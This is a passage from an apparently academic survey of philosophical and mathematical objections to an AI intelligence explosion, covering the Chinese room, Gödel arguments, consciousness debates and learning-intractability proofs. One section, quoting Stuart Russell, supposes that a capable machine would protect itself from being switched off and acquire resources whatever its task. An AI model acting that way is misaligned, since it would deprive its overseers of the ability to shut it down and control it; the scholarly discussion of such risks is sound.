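The second reply is more convincing for some abilities than for others, because a designer has to be able to tell whether it has succeeded. A machine with no social skill could still design a good mediator if it could see how many disputes each version settled, although testing would be slow because it would need real people with real disputes. Wisdom is harder to test, because people disagree about which decisions are wise and the consequences of a decision may take decades to appear. A designer that lacked wisdom might build a wise machine, fail to recognise its wisdom, and replace it with a more efficient one.

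## The view that general intelligence needs understanding, consciousness or a body

A designer that lacked wisdom might still build excellent machines. Some philosophers and scientists think that computers lack something more basic than wisdom. In their view, a computer running a program understands nothing, experiences nothing or has no real involvement in the world, so it isn't intelligent, however good its output looks. One might conclude that the singularity can't happen:

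1. An intelligence explosion requires machines with general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires understanding, consciousness or a body.
3. The machines that people are building will never have what premise 2 requires.
4. Therefore these machines will not set off an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means the same thing in the first two premises. If it means what a machine can do, premise 1 is plausible, but premise 2 needs evidence that a machine without a mind would fail at something. If it means a state of mind, premise 2 is much easier to accept, but premise 1 is doubtful, because a machine might design better machines without being in that state. So a defender of the argument has to show that AI research requires some ability that a mindless machine would lack.

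### The Chinese room

The best-known argument for premise 3 is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer that he didn't. The story doesn't include this information, so the program relies on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said that the program understood the story.

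Searle imagines doing a computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, recognizing them only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain stories and questions, and he answers the questions as well as a native speaker would. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so it wouldn't understand anything either. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or, more generally, for intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something, as a belief can be about hamburgers.

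According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. He complains that his opponents simply insist that the system understands, but his own answer also needs more support. Even if the whole system is inside the man, it doesn't follow that he knows whatever it knows. People can't report much of what their brains do, such as working out how far away a chair is.

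Other critics suggested that the computer might learn what the words refer to if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that some of the symbols reaching the man could come from a camera, and some of the symbols he sends out could move the robot's arms, without the man knowing. Critics also proposed a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man doing this by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

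Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards brains as machines, and says an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, perhaps with a different chemistry. So even if his argument succeeds, it rules out only artificial minds made by running a program.

Searle's Chinese room argument also doesn't limit what a program can achieve, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone passed in a request for better designs for AI systems, engineers who read Chinese could build from the man's answers, as they could from Block's lookup table. A program could also work out designs that nobody had found before. A man following the rules by hand would be far too slow to start an intelligence explosion, but a computer might be fast enough.

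In 1999, Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, and said that these successes were irrelevant to our questions about human consciousness and cognition. He also distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he can solve problems using mental processes that the dog doesn't have, and a pocket calculator has no intelligence at all. In the metaphorical sense, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it produces better results, and Searle readily said this of the chess computer Deep Blue. The forecast of an intelligence explosion requires machines to be intelligent only in the metaphorical sense.

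In the same review, he compares a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which couldn't digest a pizza. The comparison is reasonable for consciousness, if brains produce consciousness the way stomachs produce digestion. It works less well for engineering, because simulating a calculation gives a real answer and a simulated engineer would produce a real chip design.

Today's language models are neural networks, which work very differently from Schank's program. Searle thought this made no difference, because a machine that manipulates symbols can carry out any computation that a neural network can. With enough time and paper, the man in the room could work through a language model's arithmetic by hand.

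### Whether an explosion needs machines with motives

Searle came closer to identifying something a mindless machine couldn't do in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the main passages. Searle says that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepts that people could program robots to kill, but says computers could not set out to destroy us out of their own beliefs and desires, because they have none. He also grants that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. But he argues that if we fear a malicious machine, its malice must be real, and real malice requires consciousness.

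Searle was writing about a robot uprising, but we can extend his argument to an intelligence explosion. Designing a successor is an action, and a machine without desires has no reason to act. People might build a machine more intelligent than themselves, but it would never design a successor.

The extended argument leaves out the people who run the machines, who can ask for a better design. A company could use a single instruction to have each new model start work on its successor as soon as it beats the previous model on certain tests.

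Chalmers counts a lack of interest in creating successors among his defeaters. If Searle is right, a machine can't truly be reluctant, and the machine in Good's story that fears for its job has no real fear. But it could still act as if it were afraid, which would delay the work just as much.

One might object that people can't set every goal in advance. A researcher who gets a surprising result may decide to check her measuring equipment without being told to. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the cognitive scientist Mark Bishop holds that a robot can't form its own goals, and that any goals it seems to have at best reflect its designer's wishes.

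In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström shows how a machine could have new goals even if Searle is right that running a program doesn't give it a mind. Searle has admitted that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Some computational structures in the duplicate would then play the role that desires play in the brain, and Häggström calls these "z-desires" (z for "zombie"). If a person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, that person's duplicate can form the corresponding z-desire and behave accordingly.

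Häggström's other example is a chess program that plays many games against itself and adjusts how it values different positions. Its programmers gave it only the aim of winning. After enough games, it may come to value having both rooks on the same file in certain positions and start moving them there, though no programmer suggested it. Whether this is a real desire or only a z-desire makes no difference to whether the program wins. A program whose aim was to improve AI could similarly learn that checking surprising results helps. Bishop could still say that all its goals derive from its designer's wishes, but where the goals come from doesn't limit what the program can do.

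The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, makes the same point about danger. He says the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where people have specified what counts as a good outcome. Almost any task is easier with more computers and money, and a machine can't do it after being switched off. So whatever its task, a sufficiently capable machine would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, even without malice.

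Processes can also get out of control without anything that resembles a plan. MIRI describes how faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. Bishop himself describes two pricing programs that competed to sell a biology book on Amazon in 2011 and raised its price to $23,698,655.93. These examples show that a runaway process doesn't need a motive inside the machine. They don't make an intelligence explosion more likely, since raising a price is much easier than improving an AI.

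Searle also says in the 2014 review that anyone trying to build an artificial brain should remember that inner processes matter and external behaviour doesn't. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thinks he has this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. But Hibbard is asking what machines will do to the world, which is a different question from Searle's about how to create a mind.

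### Bodily skill, understanding and culture

Unlike Searle, Hubert Dreyfus predicted observable failures. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that much of human intelligence consists of bodily skills and practical know-how, which people acquire by coping with the world and can't reduce to rules. He and his brother Stuart later used driving as an example. A learner may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear by feel and would drive worse if she stopped to consult the rule.

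Dreyfus also asked how a program could tell which of its many facts were relevant. A cook whose kitchen is filling with smoke ignores the colour of the tiles, because she has a body that smoke can harm and she cares what happens to it. A program would need a rule for picking the relevant facts, another for deciding when the first rule applies, and so on without end.

Dreyfus's objection matters to the forecast because a machine that couldn't tell what was relevant would be a very poor researcher. But the objection is strongest against programs made of explicit rules, the main kind of AI in 1972. A neural network learns from examples rather than from rules someone has written down, so it acquires something more like an experienced driver's feel for driving. Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had needs and bodies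 like ours. He may have been right, but a machine that generalised well in some other way could still be a good researcher.

Bishop borrows another warning from Dreyfus, the "first step fallacy". A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the moon, but climbing trees will never get it there. Similarly, an impressive result in AI may not be a step towards general intelligence. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't show which AI methods will fall short. We already know that no tree reaches the moon, whereas we need independent evidence about the limits of an AI method.

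Three critics in a symposium on Chalmers's 2010 article argued that there is more to intelligence than processing information. As Chalmers reports, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield was concerned that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers replies that his argument never assumed that intelligence is information processing. Anyone who prefers to equate intelligence with understanding can restate the argument as follows:

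1. There will be machines with human-level understanding, since people could emulate a brain or use artificial evolution.
2. If so, there will be machines with greater understanding, since people can go on improving some of the methods that produce it.
3. Systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with greater understanding still.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be machines that understand far more than we do.

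This is a good reply if understanding shows in what a system can do. If we mean understanding in Searle's sense, the first step is no longer secure, because he denies that an emulation of a brain would understand anything. Artificial evolution doesn't help, since it also produces programs. Chalmers would have to defend his own view that copying the brain's structure also produces a mind, or rely on Searle's concession that some artificial machine could have the causal powers of a brain. The third step is also less secure, because a designer that judged its creations only by their output couldn't tell which understood more in Searle's sense, so it couldn't select for understanding. But this would undermine only the version of the argument about understanding, since the original is about performance.

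Chalmers says that people can give an AI a body and a culture. It could control a robot and live among other intelligent systems. Or people could emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing power. Heylighen also suggested that machines without values might improve more and more slowly until they levelled off, and that values require a rich environment. Chalmers answers that an AI with such an environment wouldn't have this problem.

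If these additions are necessary, they may still slow an intelligence explosion. A program can play a million games of chess overnight, but a robot that learns by dropping objects has to wait for them to fall. A simulation could run faster than the real world, but the robot would also learn the simulation's errors. Developing a culture may also take time, though machines could start with the enormous written record of ours.

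Bishop argues that putting a computer in a "conventional tin can robot" would not be enough to give it genuine understanding. He and Slawomir Nasuto considered robots controlled by cultured living neurons, and animals whose movements an experimenter controls by stimulating their neurons with light. Both connect real neurons to a moving body, but the experimenter imposes the behaviour from outside, whereas in an ordinary animal the body's own needs drive it. Nasuto and Bishop conclude that genuine understanding requires the right kind of connection, running in the right direction. Searle would agree that the robot isn't enough, but because he thinks a camera and arms add nothing to a program's understanding. Neither argument includes a task at which the robot would fail.

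### Bishop's permanent gap

Bishop does draw a conclusion about performance. He thinks that some broader aspects of the human mind will always be beyond AI, a difference he calls the "humanity gap". However good AI becomes, he says, a person working with it will be more powerful than the same AI working alone, so the singularity will never come. He argues that the gap exists because computers lack understanding, mathematical insight and consciousness. He relies on the Chinese room for the claim about understanding, on Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem for the claim about mathematical insight, and on his own "Dancing with Pixies" argument for the claim about consciousness.

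Bishop argues that no computation is enough for consciousness. The argument starts from the opposite assumption, that a robot's computer has an experience because of the program it runs. During the experience, the computer passes through states A, B and C. Over the same period, a rock passes through physical states that we can call 1, 2 and 3. If we match 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, then under this mapping the rock has carried out the same computation. If the computation were enough for the experience, the rock would have the experience too, and so would a cup of tea. Bishop finds this absurd and therefore rejects the assumption.

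Chalmers is one critic of such arguments. A natural objection is that the computer would have gone into different states if the robot had seen something different, while the rock would not have changed to match. Bishop's defenders can ask why something that didn't happen should affect what the robot feels now. Either way, the argument is about experience, and the rock couldn't do the robot's work.

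Only one of Bishop's three reasons, the one about mathematical insight, would imply a limit on what machines can achieve. The other two could be correct even if a person added nothing to the machine's results. A person using a pocket calculator has understanding and experiences that it lacks, but she doesn't improve its long division. Whether a person can improve an AI's research is an empirical question.

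Even if Bishop is right that a person with an AI always does better than the AI alone, teams of people and machines could still design better machines, and use those to design better ones. Such teams would be the most powerful researchers, as Vinge expected of his human routes to the singularity, but the human share of the work would limit their speed. People would always have something to contribute, though it could be anything from most of the work to a slight improvement at the end.

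### Denying consciousness but not intelligence

Many people who doubt that computers can be conscious do not doubt that they can be intelligent. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and uses Legg and Hutter's definition, which is based on achieving goals. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there probably is for a bat but not for a stone.

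Seth challenges computational functionalism, the view that computations of some kind are enough for consciousness. In the computations ordinary computers perform, the order of the steps matters but the time between them doesn't. Brains have precise timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that spread freely between cells. Digital computers can approximate many such processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly. Other biological functions, such as metabolism, depend on particular materials. Seth thinks it more likely that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and calls this view biological naturalism. He allows that life need not be carbon-based, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

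Seth also explains why people expect intelligence and consciousness to arrive together. We know that we are conscious and consider ourselves intelligent and special, so when a machine does something that seems distinctively human, such as using language, we tend to credit it with intelligence and consciousness too. He adds that it is tempting to believe we are on the verge of a singularity. But his explanation is about why people believe in conscious AI, and he doesn't present it as a refutation of the singularity forecast. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) says that current systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways and "will surely get smarter still".

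The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi joined him in a *Nature* article in October 2026. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, conclude that researchers should assume by default that AI isn't conscious. Their three reasons are:

- Intelligence and consciousness are different things, so a machine's intelligence is not enough to make it conscious. People are tempted to think otherwise about language models because they talk fluently, but not about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.
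- There are serious objections to computational functionalism.
- Some theories hold that consciousness depends on what a system is physically like. On Tononi's own theory, for instance, it depends on how the physical parts of a system affect each other, so a computer could simulate a brain perfectly without being conscious.

Seth and colleagues think silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious "no matter how intelligent it is". Their view does not limit how intelligent AI could become, so it does not change how likely an intelligence explosion is. Each premise of Chalmers's argument is about ability, and a system without experiences could satisfy all of them. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce highly capable systems that experience nothing.

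Whether a machine is conscious would matter a great deal to anyone who shares Kurzweil's hope that people will upload their minds. In his 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle says that anyone tempted to upload themselves should wonder whether the resulting hardware will be conscious. If it isn't, uploading would preserve a person's abilities but end her experience. But Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require anyone to be uploaded.

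In *AIs are not people*, the AI researcher Taylor Belrose (2026) also denies that AI can ever be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Belrose argues that AIs are software that people can copy, reset and run again, whereas every organism is a unique individual that can't return to an earlier state. This is hardly a reason to expect slow progress, because Hanson's economy of emulated workers and Ord's labour explosion both depend on running many copies of the same software.

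### Understanding without experience

Greenfield's concern was about understanding, which a machine might have without having experiences. Searle treats the two as connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject this connection can hold that running a program creates understanding without necessarily creating consciousness. The opposite also seems possible. Another version of the entry gives the example of a robot that has desires, beliefs and a dog's level of consciousness but doesn't understand language.

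Ordinary judgements about understanding give some support to the separation. A student who has just read a proof may feel strongly that she understands it. But if she can't explain a step, find the mistake in a faulty version or apply the method to a new problem, her teacher will conclude that she didn't understand it, whatever she felt. If another student can do all three easily but feels nothing in particular, nobody would say he had failed to understand the proof.

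Searle could reply that the man in the room would pass the teacher's test without understanding anything, and that passing is good evidence of understanding only in creatures like us. But then passing the test doesn't require the kind of understanding he has in mind. A machine that can do AI research either already has the understanding it needs, if understanding consists of abilities like those the test checks, or can do the research without it, if understanding is something more.

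### If biology matters for planning

In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming (2026) disputes the first of the three reasons in the *Nature* article. He objects that Seth and colleagues count any "doing, or performing functions" as intelligence. Block used the word much more strictly when he denied that a lookup table could be intelligent.

Fleming points out that scientists study consciousness in people by comparing what they do consciously with what they do unconsciously. This work has linked consciousness to functions such as making information available to many mental processes at once, or judging the quality of one's own thinking. If an AI had all of these functions, on the broad definition they would only be further evidence of intelligence, so no capacity that a scientist could measure would count as evidence of consciousness. Fleming objects that this rules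 out conscious AI by argument rather than by experiment.

Seth and colleagues could answer that these functions are good evidence in people, because we already know that people are conscious, but weaker evidence in a machine built from different materials. Even so, their definition gives no reason to ignore the weaker evidence.

Fleming's other objection matters more for the singularity. He and Nicholas Shea argue that whether a mental function depends on biological detail is an empirical question. Some neglected feature of brains and bodies might turn out to be crucial for planning or imagination. Fleming thinks it is arbitrary to suspect that consciousness depends on biology but not suspect the same of these abilities. Seth allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. MIRI concedes that a machine might need human-like consciousness to plan as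 well as we do, since nobody knows what problem, if any, consciousness evolved to solve.

A defender of the argument at the start can now point to something that a mindless machine might be unable to do. Research requires planning, and designing an experiment requires imagining how it might turn out. If digital computers couldn't do these things well, people would remain a bottleneck in research.

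This would prevent an intelligence explosion only if, among other things, an approximation of the brain weren't good enough and evolution's solution were the only one. If Seth is right about consciousness, a computer that approximates the relevant brain processes may have no experience at all, but a plan can be useful without exactly matching the one a brain would have made. And even if brains use consciousness to plan, a machine might plan by other means, such as comparing thousands of possible sequences of actions.

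The missing ingredient would also have to be impossible, or at least very difficult, to build. Fleming says it is far from clear that engineers could never reproduce it in silicon. If they couldn't, they might use other materials, as Searle and Seth both allow. That could take much longer, as could reproducing Penrose's quantum processes.

An intelligence explosion among such machines might also be slower. People can copy an ordinary program onto a thousand computers in minutes. Seth mentions "mortal computation", in which what a machine computes is inseparable from the particular hardware that computes it. If planning required such a machine, each new planner might have to be built and trained individually, and the workforce would grow more like a human population.

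Planning is easier to test than experience. Fleming suggests exposing superficial intelligence by finding a program that plays chess but fails badly when someone adds a row to the board. One could similarly give an AI a research project unlike any in its training and see whether its plan works. Repeated failures wouldn't prove that planning requires biology, since the program might only need better training. But if systems with very different designs kept failing at planning while they improved at everything else, there would be much more reason to take the biological explanation seriously.

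## Arguments that machines cannot match human abilities at all

Some critics argue that machines can never match people, however much their designs improve. They base this claim on logic, the theory of computation or the mathematics of complex systems, rather than on AI systems' failures at planning. Measuring intelligence by behaviour answers Searle but not these critics, because they deny that machines will ever behave as intelligently as people. If they are right, most versions of the singularity forecast fail, though biologically enhanced people might still start an intelligence explosion.

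### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving formulas from them. It is consistent if the rules never yield both a formula and its negation. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic has true formulas that cannot be derived in it.

Gödel showed how to construct a formula, G, that amounts to "this formula has no proof in the system". If G did have a proof, the system could verify that the proof exists, and so prove that G is false. It would then have proved both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. But G means that it has no proof in the system, so G is true.

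In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. One could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and everything the machine produces as true would be a theorem of that system.
2. So if the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula G that it can't produce as true.
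3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. Therefore the machine can't do everything that a mind can do.

An obvious response is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas answers that the improved machine has an unprovable formula of its own. Even a machine that adds such formulas endlessly must follow some finite rule, and Gödel's method also works on the enlarged system. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that guesses, adopting unproved statements as axioms and dropping any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replies that the machine must guess either at random, which is a poor imitation of intelligence, or by rules, in which case there is again a formula it can't produce.

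Alan Turing had already pointed out that a person who defeats one machine in this way doesn't defeat all machines at once, since another machine may be able to prove the formula. Lucas accepts this but thinks it irrelevant. He asks whether any single machine could do everything a mind can, so he only needs to show that each machine fails somewhere.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

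The weakest step is the third. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can usually prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove the formula that expresses its own consistency. So Lucas's argument works only if people can know that the machine is consistent, which the machine can't prove about itself.

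People plausibly do know that some simple systems are consistent. For example, most mathematicians are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But a machine that uses the stronger axioms of set theory can prove this, so knowing it doesn't set people apart from machines in general.

Lucas's argument has to work against a machine that can prove everything a human mathematician can. If the mathematician were such a machine, knowing that the machine was consistent would mean knowing that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) identifies a core objection to the argument, which is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a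 contradiction.

Lucas himself raises the objection that people are inconsistent. He answers that their inconsistencies are mistakes, which they abandon when they notice them, and not part of how the mind works. But this gives people no way to know whether they have noticed every contradiction. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a mathematician is a machine whose consistency she can't establish.

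*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, states the argument in terms of Gödel's second theorem, as the claim that for almost any consistent system, we can know that it is consistent but the system can't. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes that the system can't know this. It argues that the formula Gödel used to express consistency is stronger than consistency requires, and that arithmetic can verify its own consistency in another sense. If so, machines can have at least some of the knowledge that the argument reserves for people. Lucas could still point out that the machine can't prove G, but this would be less interesting if the machine could check that its own derivations were free of contradictions.

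### What the Gödel argument would rule out

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, it is impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. The singularity forecast requires much less, because a machine can design a faster chip without proving the Gödel formula G for its own system. Lucas himself expected people to build machines that could outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and he admitted that the question they can't answer is "niggling".

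The physicist Roger Penrose makes a broader claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He treats our ability to see that G is true as one example of a general human understanding that no computation can reproduce. If research depends on that understanding, computers might be poor researchers, which would be a serious weakness. But a sound Gödel argument would show only that computers miss truths of a special kind. We can test whether they also lack the insight needed for ordinary mathematics or engineering, and AI-written proofs of long-open problems count against Penrose's view that they do.

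Even if Penrose is right about computers, Chalmers can reply that the machine need not be a classical computer. It is less clear that this reply works against Lucas, who denies that minds are machines of any kind. But Lucas mentions the possibility that people could produce a replica of a person that no formal system represents. Such a replica could contribute to an intelligence explosion whether or not we call it a machine.

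### Computers that would have to build something better than a computer

The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued against the singularity in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article. His argument relies on a ranking of machines by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are at a level he calls M2. A machine at the next level, M3, could compute things that no ordinary computer can.

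The halting problem illustrates the difference. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine that could do so would be very useful to mathematicians. For instance, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks the even numbers in order and stops at the first counterexample, and the conjecture is true if that program never stops.

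Bringsjord's main argument is that machines at M2 can never create machines at M3, so ordinary AI will never lead to superintelligence. He also argues that people are at M3 and AI can't rise above M2, in which case AI will never even reach the human level. Chalmers makes two replies to each argument.

Against the main argument, he points out that superintelligence need not be at M3. If people are at M2, as ordinary computers are, that level already includes everything from mice to Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that level, so it may also include intelligence far greater than ours. This reply seems decisive. To resist it, Bringsjord would have to equate intelligence with computational level, which would make Einstein no more intelligent than a mouse.

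Chalmers also thinks machines at M2 might be able to create one at M3. The theory of computation rules this out only for a machine that relies on its own internal resources and on digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an ordinary AI could perhaps observe them and direct the assembly of a device that uses them, just as people lit fires long before anyone could calculate how a flame behaves.

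Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are at M3. Bringsjord has elsewhere supported the claim with Gödelian arguments, but Chalmers thinks they fail. If people are at M3 and are natural systems, then nature must contain the noncomputational processes that make our intelligence possible, and engineers might exploit the same processes in an artificial system. Bringsjord assumes without argument that people have only M2 resources for creating AI.

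### A brain too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object to the mathematics of imitating a brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which in outline is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain will behave.
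3. The brain is a complex system.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in the way required.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible, and so is the singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems have two features that defeat statistical models. Averaging over time or space loses information about the systems, and their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. In conversation, for example, a remark at breakfast may hurt because of a quarrel ten years ago, and an average of all breakfast remarks would not reveal this. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

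Rapaport objects that they confuse two meanings of "cannot" in step 4. They say it means that a solution is mathematically impossible, as it is for the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. They mostly show that existing mathematics is inadequate. They allow that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model but think the necessary revolution will never come, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

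Landgrebe and Smith arguably come closest to a logical argument when they say that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. This is a serious obstacle to predicting what a particular brain will do, but a much smaller one to building an intelligent machine. A weather model that starts with slightly inaccurate data will eventually predict rain on the wrong day but still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated engineer might soon have different ideas from the original and still be a good engineer.

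Rapaport also rejects step 1. An AI researcher usually wants a program that gets results similar to a person's, by whatever means, and human intelligence covers a wide range, so the program only has to get within that range. Landgrebe and Smith ask for much more. For instance, they want self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof, which human drivers lack. Rapaport adds that a model may be useful because it leaves things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would never manage to fly. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, which people built without a complete mathematical analysis.

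Existing AI systems are the strongest reason to doubt step 1. Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general AI. They thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network that would respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Developers have since trained language models that can converse at length on almost any subject, without modelling anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can deny that this is mastery. Rapaport himself thought in 2023 that ChatGPT only seemed to reason and plan, though he saw the missing abilities as problems for further research. But if emulation were the only way to reach human-level intelligence, it would be surprising for other methods to get this far.

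Step 4 is less open to doubt, because a model can answer a question well without predicting what the person who asked it will do next. So even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can accurately model a brain, they could be wrong that this prevents human-level AI.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume, unlike Lucas and Penrose, that human thought is a form of computation, so an algorithm for it exists. But they argue that nobody could find such an algorithm by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

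They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has the following form. Given a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

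The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is a situation drawn from D, encoded as a string of n zeros and ones.
- D is the distribution of situations paired with the behaviour of people in them.
- A(s) is the behaviour that the algorithm chooses in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might display in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking one of these human behaviours at random.
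- ε(n) (epsilon) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance.
- δ(n) (delta) is the probability with which Dr. Ingenia must find such an algorithm. Like the margin, it may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.
- K represents the available computer memory.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one of which is human in any given situation, and the algorithm must beat chance by 1/n², where n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. If n is 100, the algorithm has to be right only 50.01% of the time.

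Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time. A method that takes n³ steps for situations n bits long runs in polynomial time, and doubling n multiplies its time by 8. If the time instead doubled with every extra bit, going from 100 bits to 200 would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. One receives samples of pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which. The proof then goes as follows:

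1. Suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, it will find none that does. So the test almost always reveals which is true.
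5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is none, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption from complexity theory, roughly that no fast method, even one that uses random choices, can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They therefore reject the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce human-level AI soon.

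### What the proof establishes

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in step 2. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But the samples in step 2 come from Perfect-vs-Chance and need not have anything to do with people, so a method that could learn human behaviour might be useless on them. The proof works only if the method has to learn from any distribution that a fast program can generate. It therefore shows that no fast method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists had known in essence since 1984, and leaves open whether a fast method could learn human behaviour.

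Guerzhoy argues that something in the proof must be wrong by applying it to a different task. If D were the distribution of photographs and labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, the same proof would imply that no computer could feasibly learn to label the photographs, which neural networks learned to do years ago. It would even imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

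A problem that is hard in general can still be easy in the cases that matter. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, on the usual assumptions, but there is a fast method if each condition involves only two statements. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. Guerzhoy notes that some neural networks learn to recognise images easily because their design suits the structure of images. Nobody has proved that a similarly suitable design for human behaviour is impossible.

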